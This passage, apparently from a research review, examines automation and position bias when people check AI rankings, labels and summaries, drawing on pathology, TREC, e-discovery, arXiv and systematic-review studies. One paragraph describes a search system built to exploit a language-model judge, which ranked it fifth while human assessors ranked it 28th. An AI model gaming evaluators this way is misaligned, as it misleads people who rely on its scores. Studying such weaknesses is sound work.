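An accuracy of 67% is not impressive here, because rejecting every suggestion would have scored 57% and accepting every one 43%. Participants caught 82% of the figures with a wrong digit and about 77% of those copied from the wrong year or category of emissions, but only 31% of those that broke the rules about which emissions to count. On one table the suggestion was correct for a technical reason, and only 21% of people accepted it.

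These rates do not measure automation bias, because no group read the tables without suggestions. People who did not understand the rules would probably have made many of the same mistakes alone. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* includes an unaided group. Its participants did an easy task, sorting images by their proportions of dark and light cells. People with help from a biased AI made more errors than unaided people on one type of image, where dark and light cells were split 40 to 60. The people with AI help made almost no errors on the other types, so the difficulty of the task can't explain the errors.

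Beck and colleagues also gave some participants three correct AI suggestions at the start and others three wrong ones. This made no meaningful difference to how they handled the last seven. The result is mildly reassuring for prioritised review, in which people see the ranker's best results first and might form too high an opinion of it. But three tables are a short trial, and nobody told participants how the AI had done, so anyone who missed the early errors had no reason to become more careful.

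In trials at TREC in 2024, a language model proposed a relevance label for each document and human assessors corrected it. Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025) report in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* that the organisers found no obvious benefit over letting the model label the documents on its own.

The model's labels may already have been good enough for comparing search systems, leaving the assessors little to add, or the assessors may have kept many labels they would not have chosen themselves. Assessors who worked without suggestions were stricter than the model, so there were differences for the editors to find. Comparing the edited labels, document by document, with those from assessors who saw no suggestions would distinguish between the two explanations. The ranking of search systems is not sensitive enough to do this, because many labels can change without altering which system scores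 higher.

Balog and colleagues also describe a test in which critics of automatic judging submitted a system designed to score well with the model. It ranked fifth by the model's labels and 28th by the human assessors' labels. The gap was visible only because the assessors worked independently. If they had started from the model's generous labels, they might have left some of its mistakes uncorrected.

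In their own experiments, Balog and colleagues found that language-model judges favour rankers built on language models. When review software uses one language model to rank documents and another to label them, a high rank and a "relevant" label may therefore reflect the same bias, even though they look like independent assessments.

### Counting helpful and harmful switches

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 people who work in pathology, most with over 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, with and without AI advice. Pathologists make this estimate to check that a sample contains enough tumour DNA for genetic tests.

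The experts first estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 images without AI. After a two-week break, they judged the same images again with estimates from a working AI model, which was very accurate on about half of them and much less accurate on the rest. Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value, because one common type of DNA sequencing needs at least 25% tumour cells.

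In 67 of the 560 AI-supported estimates, the expert switched to the AI's side of the 25% line. The AI was right in 29 of these cases, and the expert corrected a mistake. In the other 38, the AI was wrong and the expert gave up a correct answer. Those 38 switches are about 7% of the 560 estimates, which Rosbach and colleagues report as the rate of automation bias. They note that earlier medical studies found rates of 6% to 11%.

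By this count the AI did slightly more harm than good, although a difference of nine in 67 could easily be chance. Yet the experts' average error fell from about 14.4 percentage points to 12.0. Both results are possible because the count depends only on which side of the 25% line an estimate falls, not on the size of its error. If the true value is 55% and an expert moves from 70% to 60%, the estimate improves by ten points but the decision stays the same.

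The 7% figure also depends heavily on how often the AI was wrong. A harmful switch can happen only when the expert starts out right and the AI is wrong. If that were true of 100 of the 560 estimates, the experts would have given way in 38% of the cases where they could have been misled. A more accurate AI would produce a lower overall rate even if the experts deferred to it just as readily, so comparing rates across studies does little to show which group is more biased.

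Some of the 67 switches may have had nothing to do with the AI. An expert who estimates 24% one week might say 26% two weeks later, and with only two possible answers, anyone who disagreed with the AI and then switched would end up agreeing with it, whatever the reason. A group that judged the images twice without help would show how many reversals to expect. The experts' reversals on images where the AI had agreed with their first answer would also show this, since its advice could not have caused them.

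### A pull without a switch

Rosbach and colleagues measured anchoring separately, by working out how well the two earlier numbers predicted each final estimate:

$$\text{final estimate} \approx \text{constant} + 0.55 \times \text{own estimate} + 0.44 \times \text{AI estimate}$$

The experts gave the AI's estimate nearly as much weight as their own. Leaving out the constant, an expert who first said 20% and then saw an AI estimate of 40% would end up at 28.6%, which crosses the 25% line and counts as a switch. An expert who first said 60% and then saw 80% would end up at 68.2%. That shift is about the same size, but it doesn't count as a switch because both answers are above 25%.

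A relevance score might similarly shift a reviewer's impression of every document a little but change the decision only for those near the borderline. An experiment that records only "relevant" or "not relevant" would then find a small effect, even though the score had influenced almost every judgement. This may be harmless in a review where most documents are obviously irrelevant, but it is more serious when people grade documents or when a second reviewer sees the first one's ratings.

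A weight of 0.44 may not be too high. Rosbach and colleagues cite research suggesting that a weight of about 0.5 is reasonable for good, independent advice, and that people usually give advice a weight of only about 0.3. The experts also moved towards the AI's estimate when it was further from the truth than their own, which is better evidence of bias. The AI influenced them less in those cases, so they seem to have recognised some of the bad advice without managing to ignore it.

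The 0.44 probably overstates the AI's influence, though. Experts who looked at an image a second time would tend to correct some errors in their first estimate, with or without help. Because the AI's number is a rough guide to the true value, some of those corrections would move toward it even if the experts had never seen it.

### Experts on their own ground

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) compares nine studies that found automation bias with four that did not. Five of the studies that found it recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Two used people with relevant expertise, but not on their normal work. The remaining three tested experts on realistic tasks and found much weaker evidence. All four studies that found no automation bias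 also tested experts on realistic tasks.

Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that much of the bias in the literature may come from participants who had no reason to try. The pattern is suggestive, but it rests on a few studies, and the subgroups add up to ten, not nine. Experts are hard to recruit, so studies of them tend to be small and can easily miss a moderate effect. The tasks also differed, as most of the studies that found bias asked people to predict the future, which is harder than judging what is in front of them.

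It is also unclear which side of this divide document review belongs on. One of the studies that Ziadeh and Knoche set aside as unrealistic found automation bias in medical students who labelled articles by topic. That task is artificial for a doctor but close to the work of systematic reviewers. Junior contract lawyers who read thousands of a stranger's emails may also have more in common with online workers than with a physician treating a patient.

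Experts can also trust a machine too little. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, because the radiologists gave them too little weight. The radiologists also double-counted evidence by treating the predictions as independent of what they had seen for themselves. A person may discount a machine in general and still become too confident when it agrees with them.

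### Who defers, and when

In the pathology experiment, people with more experience relied less on the AI. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its estimate), reliance fell by 0.06 with each step up through four bands of experience, a difference of 0.18 between people with under five years and those with over 15. But only two participants had under five years of experience. Relying less on the AI is also not always better, because an experienced pathologist who ignores it misses its good advice too.

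Expertise seems to protect people only partly from automation bias. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which clinicians resisted wrong AI advice better than the public did, but deferred noticeably more when they saw the advice before forming their own view. Digital Health Insights reports an experiment in which doctors were no better than lay people at spotting an AI's classification errors. They judged a treatment moderately effective for patients the AI had classed as unlikely to respond, even when patients recovered just as often without it. Their training may have given them little advantage because the task was to notice a pattern across a series of cases.

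Being comfortable with technology is different from knowing the subject. Among the Greek teachers, those who were younger, highly educated and confident with technology deferred most to harsh AI grades. A firm that gives its new review software to its most enthusiastic users first may be choosing the people least likely to question it.

In the pathology experiment, the AI's estimate influenced the experts more when they were under time pressure. They had a ten-second countdown for half of the images in each round.

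| | No time limit | Ten-second limit |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, working alone | 13.6 points | 15.3 points |
| Average error, with the AI | 11.7 points | 12.2 points |
| Weight on own estimate | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Weight on AI estimate | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Harmful switches | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error after a harmful switch | 19.4 points | 27.8 points |

Harmful switches were no more common under the time limit. They led to larger errors, but with only 19 cases in each column and a wide spread of errors, this could be chance. The evidence that experts gave the AI more weight under the time limit is stronger, because it draws on all the estimates. This shift may also have been sensible, since the experts' own estimates were worse when they hurried. The AI's help roughly made up for the accuracy lost to the time limit. A countdown on each image is a poor imitation of document review,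 where the pressure comes from the number of documents still to read.

Only one experiment here tested a financial incentive. Beck and colleagues offered half of their participants a £0.75 bonus, on top of a £1.95 payment, if they finished in the most accurate 10%, but accuracy did not improve. The bonus may have been too small or seemed out of reach, or people may already have been doing their best on a task whose rules they did not understand. In the dashboard experiment, reminding participants of their responsibility or of the AI's possible errors did not change the link between how they searched and how well they chose. Participants in both studies had far less at stake than a professional who could lose a client or harm a patient, so the effect of serious accountability is still an open question.

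In the annotation experiment, attitude to AI was the best predictor of performance. Participants who had expressed more negative views of AI in a survey a week earlier checked its suggestions more accurately. They caught more of its errors, though they also rejected more correct figures. Only 1,230 of the 2,784 participants had taken the survey. The rest performed much like the people with favourable views, which suggests that an ordinary group of online workers tends to accept the AI's suggestions.

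Other experiments had similar results. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, which mainly tests whether such warnings help, people who trusted medical AI more also accepted more of its biased advice, with a correlation of 0.35. *Human-AI Coevolution* summarizes *examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, in which people tried to tell real faces from synthetic ones. Those with positive attitudes to AI did worse than others when the guidance came from an AI, but not when it came from people. This suggests that the problem is trust in machines rather than a general willingness to take advice.

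Researchers can't assign attitudes at random, so scepticism may only be correlated with other traits that make people careful. Scepticism also doesn't reliably protect people from automation bias. In the hiring experiment, Wilson and colleagues found that people who thought the AI's recommendations were poor or unimportant could still, in some conditions, choose the candidates it recommended.

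## Observation of real searches, legal review and systematic reviews

Most experiments with visible verdicts used short tasks and advice the researchers invented. Records of ordinary work show what people do with real documents when the results matter to them, but few include a comparison group. The clearest evidence comes from reading lists whose order was largely unrelated to merit.

### Reading lists in an arbitrary order

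arXiv is a website where physicists post papers, often before journals publish them. Each weekday it announces the new papers in a list with full abstracts, of which only about the first two fit on a screen. In the early 2000s the list followed the order of submission, starting from a daily deadline of 4 p.m. US Eastern time. Haque and Ginsparg (2009) tested whether a paper's place in the list on that one day affected how many people read it and later cited it.

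Some authors competed for first place. In astrophysics, far more papers arrived in the ten minutes after the deadline than at any other time of day. These papers later had a median of 20 citations, compared with 9 for papers that arrived more than half an hour after the deadline, so their authors seem to have been good judges of their own work. Haque and Ginsparg therefore looked separately at papers that arrived after the rush but were still listed first, usually because nobody had submitted earlier that day. The table shows how far the median first-place paper exceeded papers lower in the list.

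| Field | Citations, all first-place papers | Citations, first by accident | Downloads, all first-place papers | Downloads, first by accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astrophysics | +83% | +44% | +82% | +53% |
| Particle physics, theory | +50% | +38% | +61% | +44% |
| Particle physics, phenomenology | +100% | +71% | +58% | +46% |

The download figures cover only the first 10 to 25 days, when most people read a new paper, so a day at the top of the list was enough to raise a paper's readership by about half. It also raised the paper's citations for years afterwards. The estimates for papers that came first by accident may be slightly too high, because days without early submissions could also have had shorter lists, and every paper on a shorter list gets more attention.

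Readers might have looked at the first paper simply because it was on the screen. But regular readers could also have noticed that good papers tended to be at the top, and so expected more from papers there. In that case, papers that reached the top by accident benefited from readers' trust in the order, which would have been justified on most days.

Attention doesn't always decline steadily down a list. A follow-up paper, *Last but not Least* (Haque and Ginsparg, 2010), found that papers near the end also did better than those in the middle. In phenomenology, papers in last place had a median of 12 citations, the same as those in first place by accident, while papers in the middle had 6. A minority of readers used a page that showed the list in reverse, and others may have concentrated again when they saw the end coming. Location explains some of the dip, because more of the middle papers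 came from Asia, whose papers received fewer citations on average. But it can't explain all of it, because European theory papers had a median of 12 in accidental first place and 8 in the middle, though the gap was smaller among North American ones, at 12 and 11.

The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American research organisation, provides a cleaner test. Every Monday it emails a list of about 20 new working papers to more than 23,000 subscribers. Feenberg, Ganguli and colleagues (2017), in *It's Good to Be First*, studied emails from 2012 to 2014, when the order depended on how quickly each paper passed administrative checks. Authors could hardly predict the order, and the employee who compiled the list said none had ever asked about it. Papers by highly cited authors were no more likely to come first.

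The first paper in each week's email received 33% more views, about 30% more downloads and 27% more citations than the other papers in that email. The average paper had 921 views and 195 downloads, so being first added roughly 300 views and 60 downloads. Views and downloads declined down the list, then rose slightly for the last paper. About half the subscribers received only papers on topics they had chosen, and often had a different paper at the top of their list, so the true effect of being first was probably larger.

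Feenberg and colleagues think busy readers skim the first few titles and then get interrupted. They found some evidence that first place mattered more in longer lists and less in summer, when subscribers may have more time. In September 2015 the NBER began to randomise the order of each announcement, which gives every paper the same chance of being first, though the first paper still has an advantage.

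No ranker ordered either list, so the results mostly measure position bias. An AI-ranked reading list would probably give the first paper a similar advantage even if no readers trusted the ranker. A ranker trained on downloads or citations would also treat the accidental advantage from list position as a sign of quality.

### Searches with an AI summary

Google now places an AI-written summary above many of its search results, so people often see an answer before any documents. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) analysed a month of browsing data shared by 900 American adults. The data included 68,879 different Google searches, 18% of which produced a summary. On pages with a summary, people clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of visits and a source cited in the summary on 1%. On pages without a summary, they clicked an ordinary result on 15%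 of visits. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16% for other pages.

The two sets of searches differed. Google produced summaries for 60% of searches that began with a word such as "who" or "why", but for only 8% of those with one or two words. Someone who asks a simple question may find the answer in an ordinary result without clicking. The researchers identified the summaries by repeating the searches in April, several weeks after people had made them, so they must have misclassified some pages. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), a regression analysis of what appears to be the same panel, also links summaries to fewer clicks and more abandoned sessions.

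Agarwal and Sen (2026) ran a field experiment that provides much better evidence of cause and effect. They explain in the online publication ProMarket that more than 1,000 people installed a browser extension for two weeks, and that it hid Google's AI summaries from a randomly chosen group. According to PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, clicks on ordinary results were 39.8% lower when a summary appeared, and searches that ended without a click were 34.5% more common. The summaries did not improve people's experience of searching. The difference in clicks calculated from Pew's observational percentages is 47%, which is not far from the experimental result.

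Fewer clicks can reflect either automation bias or sensible use of a summary, and a click log can't distinguish the two. Someone who wants to know the length of a film can sensibly stop at the summary, but someone who does the same when checking whether two medicines are safe together has used the machine's answer in place of checking the evidence. To identify over-reliance, researchers would also need to know which summaries were wrong and whether people opened the sources more often in those cases.

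### Barristers and 300 million documents

*Factors Affecting the Performance of Reviewers in a Large-Scale Technology-Assisted Review Project* (Harbison, Grossman and colleagues, 2024) gives an unusually detailed account of professionals working with rankers. It describes 18 months of tests, with a budget of about €3 million, on the document collection from a lawsuit in Ireland. The administrators of a defunct insurance company were suing its former auditors for about $1 billion, and they had to search more than 300 million documents to answer the auditors' requests. The reviewers were barristers with experience of large document reviews, and they earned commercial rates.

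The team merged 70 requests into ten broad categories and planned to review each category with both a leading commercial product and a continuous active learning system developed by Grossman and Cormack, who also co-wrote the paper. The barristers worked in pairs or groups of four and received documents in batches, usually of 100 or 200. Each barrister also judged a tenth of their partner's documents, so that supervisors could see when two people's standards began to diverge.

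In continuous active learning, the relevant documents gradually run out, so the share that reviewers mark relevant should fall. In one review by four barristers, identified in the paper as A, L, D and J, this share fell much later for J than for the others. The table shows the percentage of documents that each barrister marked relevant in selected batches; a dash means the reviewer had finished.

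| Batch | A | L | D | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 92% | 82% | 92% | 100% |
| 31 | 14% | 46% | 69% | 99% |
| 35 | 3% | 25% | 59% | 100% |
| 39 | – | 3% | 15% | 97% |
| 42 | – | – | 3% | 87% |
| 47 | – | – | – | 86% |
| 52 | – | – | – | 10% |

From batch 27 to batch 47, J marked at least 86% of every batch relevant. Harbison and colleagues conclude that J had adopted a much broader definition of relevance than the others. They saw the same thing several times, with different reviewers, categories and tools. Although their briefing notes gave the correct definition, some of these reviewers had based their own on documents they had already read, and others had learned, usually wrongly, to treat certain words as signs of relevance.

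The ranking may have contributed. After many batches in which nearly everything was relevant, a reviewer might expect the next document to be relevant too and read it less critically. J's decisions also helped retrain the ranker, which could then have selected more documents that J was inclined to accept. But the other three barristers also started with very rich batches and became stricter as the review went on. People's standards can drift in long reviews without any ranker, as Scholer and colleagues found in older test collections.

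The barristers often disagreed with each other. Paired barristers agreed on between 56% and 97% of the documents they both judged, depending on the review. For one category, one pair agreed on 89% of documents and a later pair on only 56%, although the later pair had the same briefing and discussed what should count as relevant. Solicitors who knew the case well agreed with the barristers about as often as the barristers agreed with each other. The disagreements also extended beyond borderline documents. When pairs in three categories used a four-point scale, their ratings were at least two points apart on 11% to 20% of documents. With so much variation between people, even a substantial effect of the ranking would be hard to see.

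Harbison and colleagues wrote that the batches from Grossman and Cormack's tool, which contained a higher proportion of relevant documents, "seemed to increase the chances" that reviewers would accept doubtful ones. This impression fits automation bias, but they give no measurements to support it. Roegiest and Cormack's experiment found the opposite, with people judging documents more strictly among strong candidates.

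Both results could be right if contrast was stronger in the experiment and deference was stronger among the barristers, who knew that a ranker had chosen their documents. The tools in the Irish tests also differed in other ways. The commercial tool mixed in low-ranked documents to improve its training, and Harbison and colleagues thought that this confused reviewers and made them lose track of the definition. Confusion might lead reviewers to accept fewer doubtful documents, regardless of how much they trust the tool.

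### When the check is biased too

The Irish team also tested how well the commercial tool's reviews had worked. For each category, the original reviewers ran an elusion test on a sample of the unread documents, and a different pair of reviewers repeated it. For six categories, the team also ran what it called a confusion-matrix test, which counted relevant documents that nobody had read, that reviewers had mislabelled, or that the other tool had found. The table gives the recall estimates for those six.

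| Category | Confusion-matrix test | Elusion test, same reviewers | Elusion test, different reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 94% | 94% |
| 3 | 88% | 89% | 98% |
| 4 | 54% | 40% | 54% |
| 5 | 25% | 40% | 32% |
| 7 | 43% | 67% | 93% |
| 9 | 59% | 91% | 40% |
| Average | 57% | 70% | 69% |

The elusion tests usually gave higher recall figures, and the two versions sometimes differed widely. In category 10, which had no confusion-matrix test, the original reviewers' sample implied recall of 89% and the other pair's implied 15%. In category 6, both elusion tests implied recall of 98% or more. Harbison and colleagues attribute these high figures to an ambiguous definition, which let reviewers justify marking almost everything in the sample irrelevant.

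They think reviewers judge elusion samples too strictly because every relevant document found makes the review look worse. The original reviewers certainly had that incentive, but a different pair had less reason to protect the result, and their average was almost as high. Alternatively, both groups may have expected to find nothing because they knew the ranker had already set these documents aside. That would be automation bias in the procedure meant to detect the ranker's mistakes. The results are too erratic to choose between these explanations. A team could test them by mixing the sample with documents from higher in the ranking without telling reviewers which were which.

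Part of the gap between the tests comes from what they count rather than from bias. An elusion test counts only relevant documents that nobody read, so it misses those that reviewers read and wrongly rejected. The confusion-matrix test included them. Grossman and Cormack's own tool averaged 77% on the confusion-matrix test and beat the commercial tool in all six categories. Its developers helped design and run the comparison, although a party to a billion-dollar case also had good reason to want figures that would withstand a challenge in court.

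### Ranked review against reading everything

The Irish results don't show that the barristers would have done better without a ranker. Grossman and Cormack (2011), in *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient*, compared software-assisted review with manual review of the same collection. They used data from the 2009 round of TREC, in which teams searched 836,165 Enron emails and attachments to answer requests in a mock lawsuit. For each request, law students or professional reviewers had judged a sample of about 7,000 documents. Grossman and Cormack used these judgements to estimate how well the same people would have done reading the whole collection.

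Across five requests, the two teams using software achieved average recall of 77%, compared with an estimated 59% for manual review. Their average precision was 85%, compared with 32%. People on these teams read only 1.9% of the documents on average. The difference in precision was highly statistically significant, but the overall difference in recall was not significant. Recall was much higher with software on two requests and about the same on the other three.

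Cormack's team, from the University of Waterloo, handled four of the five requests. Its reviewers first searched with their own queries, then read documents in order of relevance score, spending an average of three seconds on each. Their results show that very fast prioritised review can work well. But at that speed the reviewers may have relied heavily on the ranking, which would do little harm when the ranking was good.

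The team also rechecked high-scoring documents that reviewers had rejected and low-scoring ones they had accepted. This finds mistakes efficiently, but it favors the ranker, because reviewers who recheck only the decisions that conflict with the score never correct the mistakes they share with the ranker.

Grossman and Cormack examined 211 relevant documents that professional reviewers had rejected during manual review. They judged that 65% of the rejections were plain errors and only 4% were open to reasonable disagreement. For a request that covered football and gambling, one reviewer rejected an email asking a colleague to pay $80 for fantasy football. These reviewers weren't using a ranker, so their mistakes can't be automation bias. The mistakes more likely reflect inattention during a long task with few relevant documents.

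The comparison favored the software. Grossman and Cormack chose two of the eleven TREC teams because they seemed most likely to show its advantage. The answer key came from the manual reviewers' decisions, corrected by a senior lawyer when a team appealed. Teams appealed decisions that went against them, and critics note that the lawyer's review was not blind. The manual figures, however, might have been too high, because the samples contained a larger share of relevant documents than the full collection and so were less tedious to read. The study supports the claim in its title that software-assisted review *can* be better, but it doesn't show how often it is.

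A later simulation helps separate the ranker's mistakes from the reviewers'. In *Navigating Imprecision in Relevance Assessments on the Road to Total Recall*, Cormack and Grossman (2017) ran continuous active learning on 49 older TREC topics. They used existing judgements by professional assessors to stand in for the reviewer's decisions, and a different assessor's judgements as the answer key.

| | Recall | Precision | Documents read |
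|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the whole collection | 57% | 69% | 567,528 |
| Everything the ranker selected | 94% | 6% | 22,911 |
| Documents the reviewer accepted from that selection | 55% | 81% | 22,911 |
| With a second opinion where ranker and reviewer disagreed | 64% | 82% | 23,662 |

Of all the relevant documents, the ranker showed the simulated reviewers 94%, and they accepted 55%. They therefore rejected about two fifths of the relevant documents they saw. The ranking could not have caused these rejections, because the simulation used judgements that assessors had made more than 20 years earlier. The simulation shows that ordinary disagreement about relevance can cause a loss as large as the one in the Redgrave case without any automation bias.

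It also offers some reassurance about retraining on faulty decisions. On one topic, one assessor would have found only 34% of the relevant documents by reading everything and another 59%, but the ranker selected relevant documents almost equally well whichever assessor trained it. Cormack and Grossman conclude that inferior feedback hardly affects the ranker. However, the errors in the simulation did not depend on a document's rank, whereas the mistakes of a reviewer who defers to the ranking would. They acknowledge that the effect of a constantly updated ranking on people's feedback "has yet to be studied".

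### Screening for systematic reviews

Researchers have tested ranking tools for systematic reviews many times, usually by checking where a tool places studies that an earlier team included. In *AI-Assisted Systematic Review*, Sung, Altahsh and Garrison (2026) tested GPT-5 this way on 25 recent reviews from Cochrane, an organisation known for its rigorous medical reviews. They repeated each review's database searches, gave GPT-5 the review's criteria and one example of an included study, and had it rank the abstracts, 144,120 in total. The original reviews had included 1,123 of these publications. Of those, 535 reported the main results of a study, and the rest were supplements such as protocols.

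GPT-5 placed 79% of the main publications and 65% of the supplements in the top 15% of its rankings. But the lowest-ranked main publication came below 89% of the abstracts, and the lowest-ranked supplement below 96%. Sung and colleagues conclude that people still need to review every abstract to find every eligible study.

They also tested ASReview, a continuous active learning tool, on ten of the reviews. They gave it three included studies as examples, then labelled up to 500 abstracts per review in the order it presented them. They found 373 of the 419 included publications, or 89%, after reading at most 6% of the abstracts. The other 46 were below the point where they stopped, so the test can't show whether a team would have needed to read a little more or nearly everything to find them.

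When GPT-5 ranked the abstracts, about one in 27 of the top 15% belonged to an included publication, compared with about one in 390 of the rest. A reviewer who has rejected several hundred abstracts in a row has good reason to expect the next one to be irrelevant too. If that expectation makes them read less carefully, they could miss many of the 315 publications that GPT-5 ranked too low, even if they follow the advice to read everything.

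Hamel, Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *An evaluation of DistillerSR's machine learning-based prioritization tool for title/abstract screening*, were more optimistic about stopping early. They replayed each of ten finished reviews ten times with a tool that reordered the remaining records after every batch. A median of 47% of the records had to be screened to find 95% of those that the original reviewers had passed on for full-text reading. (The paper's abstract gives this figure as the reduction in screening, but the results section shows that it is the share screened.) By that point, in all 100 simulations, the tool had found every study that the original reviewers finally included.

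This conflicts less with the GPT-5 and ASReview results than it seems to. Hamel and colleagues read about half of each list, far more than the top 15% or the first 500 abstracts. They also knew when they had reached 95% recall, because the original teams had already screened every record. A team working on a new review has to estimate its recall, and will stop too soon if the estimate is too high.

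### How often people err without AI

Hamel and colleagues chose 95% partly because they thought it was close to the accuracy of human screeners. One of their sources was *Error rates of human reviewers during abstract screening in systematic reviews* (Wang, Nayfeh and colleagues, 2020), which examined 25 reviews that an American research centre had screened without AI. Two people had independently judged each of 139,467 abstracts. Wang and colleagues counted a decision as an error if it differed from the final list of included studies, and found that 10.76% of decisions were errors. The rate varied from about 6% to 21% between medical fields.

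An abstract went forward for full-text reading if either reviewer accepted it, so at most one of the two reviewers could have wrongly rejected a study on the final list. These studies made up 5.48% of all the abstracts, so wrong rejections can account for at most about 2.7% of the decisions. In at least three quarters of the errors, a reviewer must have accepted an abstract for a study that the team later excluded, so the error rate does not show that people miss about a tenth of relevant studies. Accepting an abstract is often the right choice when it leaves out important details.

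The published figures don't show what share of the relevant studies a single reviewer would miss. They also omit studies that both reviewers wrongly rejected, because nobody checked those again. Ranked screening therefore lacks its most important baseline, which is how often careful people reject relevant abstracts without any prior cue about their relevance.

AI-assisted screening is becoming more common. Abogunrin, Liu and Zerbini (2026), in *A systematic literature review (SLR) on the adoption of artificial intelligence-assisted SLRS*, found 111 health reviews that reported using AI, more than 90% published since 2020. The most common use was screening titles and abstracts. They rated almost half of the reviews at high risk of bias, partly because their rating method calls for two human reviewers and many teams had replaced at least one with AI. When only one person checks a ranked list,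 there is no second reader to catch relevant papers that person wrongly rejects.

Abogunrin and colleagues list rank-order bias among the drawbacks of these tools, meaning that a record's rank could influence whether reviewers include it, but they don't estimate its size. The evaluations of GPT-5, ASReview and DistillerSR can't measure it because they used decisions the original teams had already made, which no ranking could change. Roegiest and Cormack's experiment varied the mix of documents, and the abstract-screening experiment tested a visible verdict, which is a stronger cue than a place in a list. Neither experiment estimates how much rank alone changes decisions in a working systematic review.

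### Triage, and the limits of records

Field evidence on the triage of intelligence, fraud alerts and misconduct reports is limited, partly because of secrecy and partly because outcomes are harder to check than in a document review. Suppose a fraud team receives 1,000 alerts, investigates the 200 with the highest scores and confirms 50 frauds. The team knows that a quarter of the alerts it investigated were confirmed as fraud, but it doesn't know how many frauds were among the other 800.

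Even the 50 confirmed cases may partly reflect the ranking. Investigators might spend two days on an alert with a score of 95 and two hours on one with a score of 60, and they will find more fraud where they look harder. The records would then make the scores seem more accurate than they are. Misconduct reports can be even harder to evaluate, because investigators may disagree about what happened even after a full inquiry.

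Document review has a similar problem, although someone can reread the documents. If reviewers accept 60% of the documents at the top of a ranking and 2% at the bottom, the ranker may be accurate and the reviewers unbiased, or the ranker may be mediocre and the reviewers may be deferring to it. Fatigue and drifting standards could also contribute. A second reading by an expert would show how many decisions were wrong, but not how many the same reviewers would have got wrong if they had seen the documents in a different order.

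In the Irish case, another group of barristers could have judged the same documents as J in shuffled order. If they had also become too lenient after several thousand documents, the more likely cause would have been the length of the task rather than the ranking, and if they had not, the ranking would have been the more likely cause. The team had the money and reviewers for this comparison, but it ran its tests to decide which tool to use.

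## Tests of warnings, labels and disclaimers

The easiest response to automation bias is to tell people about it. The message can be a general caution that AI makes mistakes, a notice that a particular ranking leans one way, a mark on a single doubtful item, an explanation of how the system tends to go wrong, or a reminder that reviewers are responsible for the decision. More specific messages take more knowledge to write. For example, only someone who has already checked the documents can mark the ones the ranker misplaced.

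### Distrust or better judgement

People who have read a warning may reject more of a machine's output without getting better at spotting its mistakes. Suppose a tool labels 1,000 documents as relevant or not relevant and gets 900 right. Without a warning, reviewers accept 95% of the right labels and 60% of the wrong ones. The table adds two hypothetical warnings, one that makes reviewers suspicious of every label and one that makes them read more carefully. The measure d′ shows how well reviewers tell right labels from wrong ones, and a higher criterion means they need more convincing before they accept a label.

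| | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels accepted | d′ | Criterion *c* | Mistakes per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 95% | 60% | 1.39 | −0.95 | 105 |
| Warning that makes people suspicious | 87% | 40% | 1.38 | −0.44 | 157 |
| Warning that makes people careful | 97% | 50% | 1.88 | −0.94 | 77 |

The suspicious reviewers catch 60 of the 100 wrong labels and the careful reviewers catch 50, so researchers who counted only caught errors would choose the wrong warning. The suspicious reviewers also reject 117 correct labels, and they make more mistakes in total than people who saw no warning. The warning that made them suspicious is better than no warning only if accepting a wrong label is more than 3.6 times as bad as rejecting a correct one.

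Researchers can separate the two effects only by reporting how often people accept correct output and how often they accept incorrect output. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports both for an experiment with 308 people. When a language model explained its answers, people relied more on both correct and incorrect ones, which looks like a criterion shift. They relied less on incorrect answers when the model gave sources or when its explanations were inconsistent. This drop reflects better discrimination only if people still rely on the correct answers.

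For a ranked list, the equivalent test would compare warned and unwarned reviewers on documents the experimenters deliberately misplaced and on the rest. A warning can do harm even if it removes all deference to the ranking. In the earlier example with 10,000 documents, a reviewer who ignored the ranking would recover the 30 relevant documents lost in the lower part of the list, but would lose 60 near the top and add 592 false alarms.

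### General cautions

Google puts a banner above some search results to warn people that the information may be unreliable. *Misinformation does not reduce trust in accurate search results* (Williams-Ceci, Macy and Naaman, 2024) tested this banner in the last of three preregistered experiments, which together had 3,196 American participants. Participants saw ten results for a question about Covid-19, with the accurate results in random order. They clicked the one they would use to answer the question, then rated the trustworthiness of one or more results on a scale from 1 to 5.

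Across the three experiments, each step down the page cut the odds of a click on an accurate result by 16%, so the tenth result had about a fifth of the odds of the first. But rank had no detectable effect on how trustworthy or relevant people thought a result was. This suggests that people click near the top mainly because it is quick. If so, a warning that reduces their trust in the results may not change where they click. People gave their ratings afterwards, with a single result highlighted and time to think, so the ratings could still have missed a bias that affects people as they choose.

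The last experiment had 1,200 participants and used questions that medical sources disagreed on, such as whether to wear two masks. The researchers attributed the results to unfamiliar sources. Some participants saw Google's banner about quickly changing results, others saw the researchers' own banner about the sources' unknown reputations, and the rest saw no banner. Google's banner had no measurable effect on trust. The reputation banner lowered trust in accurate results from 2.72 to 2.47.

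Williams-Ceci and colleagues call this a possible backfire, but accept that it might be rational. The banner was true, since most participants would not have known these sources, so some loss of trust in them was reasonable. Trust in the false results appeared to fall about as much as trust in the accurate ones, but some conditions had as few as 50 ratings of false results, and those ratings were already so low that they could hardly fall further. The experiment therefore can't show whether the banner made people more distrustful in general or better at telling accurate results from false ones.

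The reputation banner may also have led people to rely less on rank. With each step down the ranking, the odds of a click fell by 14% with that banner, 17% with no banner and 21% with Google's banner. Only the difference between the two banners was significant, and the researchers report that this finding changed in their preregistered analysis.

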